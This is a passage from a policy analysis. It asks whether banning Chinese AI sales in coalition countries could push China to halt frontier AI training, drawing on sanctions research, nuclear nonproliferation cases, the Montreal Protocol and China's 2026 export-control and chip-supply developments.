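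The 2024 figure includes several months of American sales, so 2025 is a better test. Growth slowed to 4% that year. Kaspersky (2026) reports that sales to businesses rose 16%, so sales to consumers must have fallen unless businesses made up less than a quarter of the total. The American ban may explain some of any such fall, since Kaspersky had been a popular home antivirus program in the United States. New customers elsewhere more than made up for the lost sales. Kaspersky also faced less competition in Russia, because several Western security companies had left in 2022.

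Like Huawei, Kaspersky had no obvious way to get its customers back. It had already moved some of its data processing from Russia to Switzerland, and it offered to let outsiders check its products. The Commerce Department decided these measures were not enough, because the company would still be under Russian jurisdiction.

Hikvision is a more useful comparison than DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, because Hikvision is listed in Shenzhen and its accounts are public. DJI is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot measure what it lost when American regulators stopped approving new foreign-made drones in December 2025. Hikvision's largest shareholder is a state-owned defence electronics group.

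Congress barred US government agencies from buying Hikvision's cameras starting in August 2019. That October, the US government added the company to the Entity List, which already included Huawei, over Hikvision's role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In 2022, American regulators stopped authorizing its new models for sale. Between 2018 and 2024, Hikvision's research spending more than doubled and its foreign sales roughly doubled, as it sold more in developing countries. Its profit fell from 16.8 billion yuan in 2021 to 12.0 billion in 2024, but probably more because of weak spending by Chinese local governments than the loss of American customers.

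Hikvision is also the only excluded seller that has changed any of the conduct the United States objected to. By the end of 2024, five years after the first sanctions, it had ended five surveillance contracts with local governments in Xinjiang. This was a small concession. The contracts were worth little to a company of Hikvision's size, and it continued to sell surveillance systems to the Chinese police.

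### Why ZTE gave way

In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and North Korea and agreed to pay $892 million. The Commerce Department then found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible. On 15 April 2018 the department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software for most of its products, and within four weeks it had stopped its main business operations.

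ZTE settled on 7 June, agreeing to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow against future violations, replace its whole board and accept US-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. President Xi had asked President Trump to help the company, and Trump publicly supported a deal. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July.

ZTE had willing customers throughout, including China's state-owned phone companies, but it had nothing to sell them, and no subsidy could have fixed that quickly. Its revenue fell 21% in 2018 and it cut research spending by 16%, whereas Huawei increased research spending in a year when its revenue fell 29%. Part of the difference is that Huawei was better prepared. It had stockpiled components after seeing what happened to ZTE, and it already had a strong chip design unit.

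However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing components, because the United States had also made ZTE a clear offer. The terms were affordable and let ZTE go on making the same products. Huawei never received comparable conditions for regaining both its suppliers and its Western customers. If the United States had told ZTE to give up developing 5G, Beijing might well have preferred to let the company shrink and move its engineers to Huawei.

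The same pressure would also be less effective today. ZTE's near-collapse convinced many Chinese officials and companies that they needed domestic suppliers, which they have spent years developing.

### American AI developers without China

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn little or nothing from AI services in mainland China. Google moved its search engine out of the mainland in 2010, when it stopped censoring results. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the companies do not offer them there. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Chinese developers in 2024.

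In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive estimated the loss at a few hundred million dollars of revenue, perhaps 4–8% of the company's annual recurring revenue, which was then a little over $5 billion. By mid-2026 that figure had grown to about $65 billion, and the lost sales had no visible effect on Anthropic's ability to pay for larger models.

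American developers' growth without China is limited evidence that a frontier programme can do without a major foreign market, because China's AI market is small by revenue. The seven leading Chinese developers had a combined ARR of $10.7 billion in mid-2026, including their foreign sales. Half of a market that size would have given American companies about $5 billion, or 5% of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. American models cost more, so the true figure might be higher, but even twice as much would be only 10%.

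The four Chinese specialist labs would lose a much larger share of their sales, perhaps a quarter to a half, and access to countries that together spend roughly ten times as much on AI as China does. A comparable loss for OpenAI would be exclusion from the United States, Europe and Japan, leaving it to rely on sales to the rest of the world. Investors would probably not have given OpenAI tens of billions of dollars if it could sell only there.

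The comparison is closer for Tencent and Alibaba. Their Western AI sales are small compared with the rest of their business, as Chinese sales would be for Google.

Being shut out of China also made Google willing, at least for a time, to change a product to get back in. In 2018 it was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, but dropped it after employees and politicians protested. Beijing wanted control over what Chinese users could read and did not ask Google to stop its research in California, a demand that Google would almost certainly have refused.

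### What the companies were never offered

These are only a few famous cases. A small company that closed after losing its Western customers would be much harder to find, so this selection probably makes companies look more resilient than they are.

Huawei, Hikvision and ZTE also had a huge home market where the state favours domestic suppliers. A company from a small country could not have replaced its foreign customers so easily. The cases are therefore a much weaker guide for a developer in the Gulf than for Chinese AI developers, who have the same home market.

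A bigger difference between Huawei and the specialist labs is their funding. Huawei paid for its research through its worst years with profits, savings and bank loans, whereas Z.ai and MiniMax rely on investors. Huawei's experience is therefore a better guide to what a technology group could survive than to what a specialist lab could.

Most importantly, Huawei and Kaspersky had no offer to accept. Western governments objected to them largely because of the countries they came from, so neither could have regained its customers by changing its behaviour. Their refusal to change is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to a real offer. ZTE was given clear terms and accepted them, and ByteDance eventually gave up control of TikTok's American business when a sale would let the app keep operating. Two cases are too few to prove that a clear offer leads companies to comply, especially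 since both companies also faced unusually severe threats. Both also kept their engineers and technology, which a halt to frontier AI would require a developer to stop using for its most important work.

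## What sanctions and trade bans have done to programmes that governments wanted

Only a government can agree to a halt, so the record of economic pressure on governments matters more than what happened to Huawei or ZTE. Estimates of how often sanctions work range from about one case in twenty to one in three, and sanctions work worst against rivals and programmes already under way. However, the threat of American sanctions probably kept many states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. A trade ban also helped bring every country into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China's frontier AI programmes lack most of the features that made those two efforts succeed, but a future programme in the Gulf would have more of them.

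### Two counts of the same cases

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 174 episodes of sanctions between 1914 and 2000. They gave each episode a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied these scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partial result is enough (3 × 3). By this standard sanctions succeeded in 34% of 204 observations. (Some episodes had several targets, goals or phases.)

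Success depended on the goal and on how friendly the countries had been beforehand. Costs in the table are yearly averages as a share of the target's national income. Some leave out Iraq, which lost far more than any other country.

| Goal | Success rate | Friendly target | Neutral target | Hostile target | Cost to target in successes | Cost to target in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
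| Modest policy change | 51% | 50% | 68% | 13% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Change of government | 31% | 46% | 22% | 15% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 21% | 20% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Weakening the target's military | 31% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Other major policy change | 30% | 56% | 29% | 0% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| All | 34% | 46% | 33% | 19% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Giving up frontier AI would probably count as another major policy change. Sanctions aimed at such changes never worked against hostile targets, and worked against autocracies only 9% of the time. This classification is debatable, since the 1990 edition of the study treated nuclear nonproliferation as a modest change. But even sanctions with modest demands succeeded against hostile targets only 13% of the time. Import bans alone, the closest match to market exclusion, succeeded in three of six cases, but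 six cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 successes that the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* had found among 115 cases. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Only five cases passed. In 18 others, he found that military force, the threat of it or a foreign-backed coup had decided the outcome. In eight, the target had made no meaningful concession. Six were ordinary commercial disputes, and three were unclear. His success rate is about 4%, or 6% after he removed 30 cases he thought did not belong in the data.

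Some of Pape's corrections to Hufbauer and colleagues' count of sanctions successes are hard to dispute. The 1990 edition credited sanctions with India's takeover of the state of Hyderabad in 1948, although the Indian army had conquered it in four days. It also credited them with Greece's retreat from a border conflict in 1925, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and made a show of naval force instead. Other corrections depend on the purpose of the count. White-minority rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions and a growing guerrilla war. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions contributed to such an outcome, while Pape asks whether they could have produced it without force. Pape also did not check the cases counted as failures for missed successes, so his recount could hardly have raised the success rate.

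Pape's standard is the better guide for a coalition that relies on market exclusion alone. The higher figures are more relevant if the coalition also uses input denial and general sanctions, as it would under MIRI's draft treaty.

Pape also found no reliable link between the cost of sanctions and their success. Iraq did not give way even though sanctions took 48% of its national income for more than five years. But Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost their targets about twice as much as failed ones. The disagreement may come partly from cases such as Iran in 1951, which lost 14% of its income, and Rhodesia, which lost 13%. Pape attributes those outcomes to a coup and a guerrilla war, respectively, rather than to sanctions.

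Whoever is right about heavy sanctions, a ban on Chinese AI would be a very light one. It would remove perhaps $1.6–3.6 billion of yearly sales from an economy of roughly $20 trillion, or at most 0.02%. When sanctions aimed at a major policy change failed, the target had lost, on average, about 40 times as large a share of its income. The average loss in successful attempts was 5.5%, which for China would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

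### Why rivals concede less

Hostile countries resist partly because they expect to quarrel again. Drezner (1999), in *The sanctions paradox*, argues that a government under pressure thinks about later disputes as well as the present one. In simplified form, it gives in only if

cost of continued sanctions > value of the policy + damage to its position in later disputes.

Conceding to an ally's sanctions does little damage, because neither government expects the other to exploit the concession. A rival fears that giving in will invite more demands and leave it weaker when they come. This expectation of further conflict also makes governments more willing to sanction rivals than allies, so they use sanctions most readily where they gain least from them.

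Drezner contrasts Israel with Iraq. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees to stop Israel from building new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused and lost the next election, and its successor agreed to a freeze. Iraq suffered much heavier sanctions after it invaded Kuwait, but it stayed until an American-led coalition drove it out.

China and the United States plainly expect more disputes, and China would enter them much weaker if it alone gave up frontier AI. Under a halt, however, the United States would stop too, which is the best reason to think China might concede more than rivals usually do. China would still need inspections it trusted, and it would have to accept whatever lead American developers had when the halt began.

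### Threats that never became sanctions

Counts of imposed sanctions miss many successes, because a government that gives in to a threat never faces the sanctions. In the simplest models of bargaining, each government knows how determined the other is and can compromise on the demand, so either the target gives in at once or nobody makes the threat. Sanctions come into force mainly when one government has misjudged the other's resolve or when compromise is impossible, so these are the cases least likely to end in concessions.

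Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that only five of the 116 cases in Hufbauer and colleagues' 1990 data ended at the threat stage. Four of those were complete successes. For a larger sample, he used 195 disputes in which the United States had pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American law sets out formal procedures for these disputes, so the threats are easy to find. The target made significant concessions in 67% of the disputes that ended at the threat stage, but only 42% of those where the United States imposed sanctions. The gap was widest for labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven rounds of sanctions did.

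Most of these disputes matter far less to a government than its army does. Drezner accepts that threats of sanctions may fail more often when security is at stake, but he still expects them to work better than imposed sanctions. He mentions that Russia used economic threats to extract large concessions from neighbouring countries, including the transfer of nuclear weapons.

A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), records threats separately from sanctions, and its original version has 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that Bapat and colleagues found in this data that threats of severe costs are far more effective. In *Sending a Message*, Peterson (2013) studied American threats over the same years and found that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against someone else.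 He found weaker evidence that carrying out a threat makes the next target more compliant.

Both findings weaken the case for market exclusion. A ban on AI sales would cause only a small loss. The American government also talked in July 2026 about banning Chinese models but did not do it. That was not a formal threat, but Chinese officials would probably remember it if a coalition formally threatened a ban.

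Persistence alone probably would not make a coalition's ban work. In the eight cases that Pape judged successful or unclear, the target gave in after an average of 14 months, while the cases decided by force lasted 30 months.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that governments want for their security. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studied how the threat of sanctions affected nuclear programmes. He used statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

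Miller argues that a threat of sanctions works only if it is believable and the target has much to lose. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required penalties for countries that took certain steps towards a bomb, which made the threat much more believable. Miller uses a country's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the American troops on its territory to measure how much it had to lose (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019, discussing his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*). Once the laws were in place, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes.

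Sanctions on nuclear weapons programmes already under way mostly failed. Nicholas Miller of Brown University attributes this to the success of the threat of sanctions, which deterred governments with a lot to lose from starting programmes. The United States therefore ended up imposing sanctions mainly on inward-looking governments that needed little from it. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

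Other things changed in the same years. Julia Macdonald, a contributor to the discussion of Miller's book, thinks it is difficult to separate the effect of American sanctions from that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that began restricting sales of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s. Andrew Coe adds that the Soviet Union also opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and worked with the United States to prevent it. Both still find Miller's evidence on sanctions convincing. Coe's objection matters a great deal for AI, because the other great power would be the target of the pressure instead of helping to apply it.

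### Taiwan, Pakistan and North Korea

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. By the mid-1970s it had a research reactor from Canada and was preparing to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. But it relied on the United States for reactor fuel, weapons and protection from China. Washington threatened to end nuclear cooperation, and in 1976 Taiwan promised to stop the extraction work.

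Taiwan later resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and American officials then made Taiwan close the reactor. Pape counts the 1976 promise as a failure because Taiwan broke it. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) uses Taiwan to argue that a threat can stop even a running programme if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Both readings fit the facts. The United States needed 12 years and an informer to enforce the promise, even though few governments depended on the United States more than Taiwan's did.

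South Korea gave way faster, cancelling its purchase of a French plutonium plant in 1976 under American and Canadian pressure. Pape accepts this as one of five successes, though he says the reasons for it are unclear.

Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, soon after losing a war with India, and India's nuclear test two years later made the programme more urgent. France backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium plant, partly because of American pressure. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead, using a stolen European centrifuge design and parts from foreign suppliers. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. In 1981 it offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package despite the nuclear programme. It cut off aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left, but by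 then Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan tested several in 1998, about two weeks after India's tests.

Giving up a bomb was harder for Pakistan than for Taiwan because Pakistan could not count on American protection. The United States also dropped its sanctions on Pakistan once other needs mattered more. A coalition that depends on China for magnets and batteries might do the same.

Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, is more sceptical than Miller about American influence. His cases include South Korea, Pakistan, Iran, and West Germany's nuclear exports to Brazil. But they cover 1972 to 1980, and most of the pressure came before the new laws made American threats believable.

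North Korea is the closest case to a test of shutting a country out of foreign markets. In 2017 the UN Security Council banned purchases of its coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, which made up most of its exports, and limited its fuel imports. Its official exports fell by more than 80% the following year. North Korea paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests and met with the United States, but it kept producing nuclear material and resumed long-range missile tests in 2022. The loss of export income may have helped persuade its leaders to negotiate, but it did not make them give up their weapons programme.

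### Whether giving in brings relief

*The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller's 2019 commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the United States weakens its later threats by repeatedly punishing countries even after they have limited their weapons programmes. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief, and eight years later NATO bombing helped overthrow its government. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although Iran was complying.

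North Korea's case is less one-sided. A 1994 agreement froze its plutonium production for eight years. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, including lighter sanctions, and North Korea secretly started enriching uranium.

Bell et al. (2023) argue that agreement between American political parties used to make the country's nonproliferation promises believable over the long term. A president can now cancel a predecessor's deal within a few years, but an AI halt might have to last for decades. A promise to lift the ban would be somewhat more believable if several countries each put the terms for lifting it into law, because China could then expect to regain at least part of the coalition's market even if the United States broke its promise.

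### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of trade restrictions that helped to build a universal agreement. It limits CFCs and several related substances. At the time, manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and by 1993 they could not export CFCs to them either. From 1993 they also could not import products from those countries that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty therefore combined market exclusion with input denial. Members also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was impractical.

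Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on its first day in 1987, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, because each new member made it more costly for the others to stay out. It is hard to say how many countries joined for this reason, since the restrictions worked mostly as a threat. The usual example is South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars and joined in 1992, the year before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect.

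China and India held out for money before joining the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 the richer members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. The trade restrictions probably made staying out unattractive, but the payments and the extra time seem to have mattered at least as much to the two largest holdouts.

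Complying with the Montreal Protocol also cost little compared with its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. Consumers could still buy refrigerators, and switching coolants made no country weaker, so the trade penalty had to overcome only a small reluctance.

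A halt would leave existing AI models in use, and these would serve a company that only wants to answer customers' questions fairly well. They are a poor substitute for the next model if a government wants a military lead, so the trade penalty would have to outweigh something much more valuable than CFCs.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country outside the treaty could escape the trade restrictions by showing that it obeyed the limits. A similar provision would suit AI well. A coalition could readmit Chinese developers if China stopped frontier training and allowed inspections, even if China never signed the agreement. Beijing could then present its decision as its own policy rather than a surrender to foreign pressure.

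### How a frontier AI programme compares

| Condition | Taiwan | Pakistan | Montreal Protocol | China's frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | American protection, weapons and reactor fuel | American aid, which it could do without for years | export markets and supplies of CFCs | few AI sales, but many advanced chips |
| Timing | already under way | already under way | CFC use already widespread | already under way |
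| Motive | security against China | security against India | cheap cooling and export income | commercial and strategic |
| Demand | give up a route to the bomb but keep American protection | give up its answer to India's bomb | switch to substitutes, with extra time and money | stop frontier training while others stop too |
| Way back in | continued American support | aid returned although the programme continued | join, or obey the limits from outside | possible, but hard to believe |

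China most clearly lacks the dependence on coalition countries that would give them leverage over its programmes. No coalition country protects China, stations troops there or gives it much aid, and AI sales add little to its trade. Its need for advanced chips is closer to Taiwan's need for reactor fuel, but Taiwan could not have replaced the fuel and American protection within a few years, while China is already building a chip industry.

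The demand that China halt frontier AI training is smaller than it looks, which would make it easier to win through trade pressure. Jacob (2023), a study of sanctions on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, distinguishes between slowing a nuclear programme, stopping it and rolling it back. A halt would stop frontier training but would not require China to destroy its existing models. It would also treat the United States and China more equally than the nuclear treaty system, which let the United States keep its bombs while other countries did without.

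AI programmes also differ from nuclear weapons programmes in how long they need funding and where it comes from. Once Pakistan could build a bomb, it had what it wanted, and later sanctions could not take the knowledge away. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a government has to keep paying to stay at the frontier, and pressure can still matter years after the programme began, unless the programme reaches superintelligence. A bomb programme sells nothing, so trade sanctions affect it only through the country's wider economy. A ban on AI sales removes some of a programme's own income, though most Chinese developers could easily replace it.

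Miller's findings suggest that countries are easier to deter before they have started a programme. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, for example, host American troops, buy American weapons and need American chips. A clear rule that they would lose that support if they started a frontier programme might well deter them, provided the coalition announced it before they had invested heavily. Banning sales of their AI would add very little to that threat.

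Market exclusion could also help keep the coalition together. A member that left to start its own frontier programme would lose the markets where its developers earn most of their money. France's Mistral, for example, sells mainly to customers in Europe and the United States and could not easily replace them.

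## Whether China's frontier programmes are run for sales or for national strategy

Beijing seems to want AI for domestic growth, security and independence from foreign suppliers. Selling models to coalition countries adds little to any of these. The export limits it drafted in October 2026 would not restrict API and app sales abroad, but would let it block deals that transfer the most advanced technology. Access to chips matters much more than foreign sales. Tencent has plenty of money, yet it announced in November that new American limits on computing power would delay its next model. By a rough calculation, strict limits could set a Chinese lab back about eight months, compared with about two weeks if MiniMax lost every overseas customer.

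### AI for growth and exports

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Goujon and colleagues, who give 2029 for the second target instead of the plan's 2030, call the targets vague and hard to quantify. Even so, Beijing clearly wants AI in factories, hospitals, transport and government offices.

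Chinese developers could meet these targets without selling anything abroad. They probably don't need the world's best model either, since a cheap one that is nearly as good will do for most factories. The home market is already producing new revenue quickly. Tencent launched an office agent called WorkBuddy in March 2026, and by November its annualized revenue had passed $500 million, about as much as Rhodium's mid-2026 estimate for all of DeepSeek. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) points out that Tencent got this figure by annualizing a single, probably unusually strong week. The figure may also include money that Tencent has to pass on to the developers of other models WorkBuddy uses.

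President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that China would help other countries develop AI, promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of people, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). Free models and training bring influence, and perhaps later orders for Chinese equipment, but little direct revenue. Many of the likely recipients are developing countries outside the coalition, where a ban would not apply.

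Rhodium argues that China's advantages in AI depend on access to foreign markets. This is the best argument that those markets matter to Beijing, but it is mainly about robots, cars and network equipment. A ban on Chinese AI might remove $1.6–3.6 billion of yearly sales, equivalent to less than 0.1% of the about $3.8 trillion of goods China exported in 2025. If Beijing cares mainly about exports, a rule against connected products would worry it far more than a rule against models.

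If growth is the main aim, Beijing would also lose relatively little from a halt, since Chinese companies could keep installing today's models for years. A modest penalty might then be enough to change Beijing's mind, as in Nordhaus's climate club. So the main obstacle to the coalition is anything Beijing wants from frontier models that existing ones can't provide.

### AI for security and independence

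Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in the spring of 2026, can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said China needed a Mythos of its own. Zhou sells security software to the government and would profit from such a programme, but officials seem to share the fear. Goujon and colleagues expected in August that China would have a comparable model within months.

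A government that fears cyberattacks wants a strong model for its own defence, whether or not foreign customers pay for it. The model also needs to be close to the frontier, since one a generation behind may miss flaws that the best model finds.

The same fear could also make Beijing more willing to accept a halt. Goujon and colleagues think this fear is pushing both governments towards common rules for releasing the strongest models. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A halt would protect China from the next model like Mythos. That protection is worth far more to China than API sales, but it would be a reason to join even without any ban.

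Beijing's attitude to American chips is better evidence of its priorities than its speeches are. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to push its own industry towards self-reliance. A government that wanted only growth, or only the strongest model as soon as possible, would let its companies buy the best chips they could get. Beijing accepts slower progress now so that no foreign government can cut off its supply later. If it is willing to give up computing power for independence, it would probably give up some foreign customers too.

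### Export limits that spare foreign sales

In early summer 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to The Straits Times, the limits might have applied only to future models. They could still have been expensive for the labs, because foreign customers mostly pay for a lab's newest models. Beijing was thus considering giving up much of the income that a coalition ban would take away.

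A much milder proposal followed on 16 October, when China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. A large model would be restricted if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten in certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the parameter limit.

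The ministry's spokesperson explained to Xinhua how the draft would treat different kinds of foreign business.

| Business abroad | Treatment under the draft | Who earns money this way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API access, apps, websites and hosted software | outside the controls | MiniMax and most other labs |
| Small versions that run on a customer's device | outside the controls | device makers and their suppliers |
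| Restricted model in the developer's own cloud abroad | may qualify for an automatic licence | technology groups with foreign data centres |
| New open release | automatic licence | little direct revenue |
| Model already published openly | outside the controls | Moonshot, if American clouds agree to pay for K3 |
| Restricted model installed on a foreign customer's machines | export licence | Z.ai, on a small scale |
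| Core technology of models trained on sensitive state data | banned | probably nobody |

The draft therefore puts very little current income at risk. Z.ai's installed systems brought in about $19 million in the first half of 2026, including sales to Chinese customers. The larger risk is to future deals. Moonshot would probably need a licence if it kept its next model closed and let Microsoft run the model on Microsoft's own servers for a share of the revenue. Deals like that could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Beijing could veto them or approve them all.

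While the ministries finish the rules, they already require companies to register some transfers, including licences for overseas use. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Beijing evidently did not want to hold up the two companies' foreign business.

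Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China and sell access abroad. The draft's history supports this view. The ministry says it listened to the main companies beforehand, according to 凤凰网. The published draft omits the limits on ordinary foreign access. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials had also asked whether to stop foreign factories from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The draft instead offers automatic licences to companies that send AI chip designs abroad for manufacture.

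But a government that cared only about security might have made the same distinction. A developer that sells access can monitor how customers use a model and cut them off, but no one can recall a copy on a foreign server. So the draft is only moderate evidence that Beijing values the money, and stronger evidence that the money comes second, because Beijing wants a veto over the deals with the highest profit margins.

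EconoTimes reports that researchers at major Chinese labs have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad. This is unsettled, and the answer could reveal more about whether the programmes are run for sales or for national strategy. If the rules cover this, Beijing will be restricting its labs' access to rented foreign chips while they are short of computing power, which would hurt them much more than losing a few licence fees.

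### What the labs want and who could order a halt

The heads of Chinese labs describe goals beyond sales. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in a July 2026 memo that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had told investors that he puts the same goal ahead of short-term profit. Such statements also help to raise money, so how the labs use their computing power is better evidence. DeepSeek uses its computing power to train models rather than sell more access, which is consistent with what Liang says. Z.ai is harder to judge. It has raised prices and moved quickly into API sales, as a company run for profit would, but it also spends more than twice its revenue on research.

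For a founder like Liang, customers are one way to pay for research. If they disappear and investors or the state pay instead, he has no reason to change course. Executives at Alibaba or Tencent answer to shareholders and might close a frontier lab if it endangered their other businesses. But its researchers and chips could then move to another Chinese lab, so the country's frontier effort would continue.

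Only the central leadership could stop all the labs at once. It already intervenes in the industry. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Officials have also discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups, and The Straits Times reports wider travel restrictions on leading AI researchers at private companies. None of these measures limits training. Halting it would require a new rule and inspectors in data centres, but Beijing would have little trouble making companies obey.

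China's government has shut down a much larger business before. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Press reports often put the industry's revenue at about $100 billion a year. New Oriental, one of the biggest companies, dismissed about 60,000 people. China's leaders could therefore order a halt to frontier AI development. But since they were willing to destroy an industry of that size for social policy, they are unlikely to give up a strategic programme over a few billion dollars of foreign sales.

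Lost sales could influence these leaders only through the companies. The October draft is mildly encouraging, because the commerce ministry consulted developers and left their foreign sales alone. But the state gave up almost nothing by sparing those sales. A halt would require it to give up far more, and labs that want to build general intelligence would be unlikely to lobby for one.

### What the chip shortage did in November 2026

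On 15 November the US Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, released a rule on renting advanced chips abroad, which it says is meant to keep Chinese customers and others from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes it harder for foreign factories to make advanced chips for designers the US has not approved.

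On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that limits on both rented and owned computers would inevitably affect training and that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model might take longer, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). 卫夕指北 reports that Tencent had withdrawn from some prepaid computing contracts. Its cloud revenue and its capacity to answer users' requests were unaffected so far. The shortage had slowed research while sales continued, whereas a ban on foreign sales would reduce sales and let research continue.

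Tencent was not short of money, even though prepayments for computing took it from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash at the end of June to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt three months later. Without those prepayments, its free cash flow for the quarter would have been positive. It plans to keep capital spending near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.

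Alibaba expects slower cloud growth over the coming year, with a return to its earlier pace in 2028, and plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Its cloud business took in 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, or 244 billion a year at that rate. If the chip shortage cut its growth by ten percentage points, Alibaba would lose about 24 billion yuan ($3.6 billion) of revenue a year. That equals the highest estimate of what a coalition ban would cost all Chinese developers combined. Chip controls can therefore do more commercial damage than a ban on sales, and they also damage research.

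Z.ai has also delayed its next model because of the restrictions, according to reporting cited by EconoTimes. The company already answers most of its customers' requests on Chinese chips, and in January 2026 it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's. The delay suggests that Chinese chips cannot fully replace Nvidia's for large training runs, because otherwise an American rule on renting should not have held Z.ai up.

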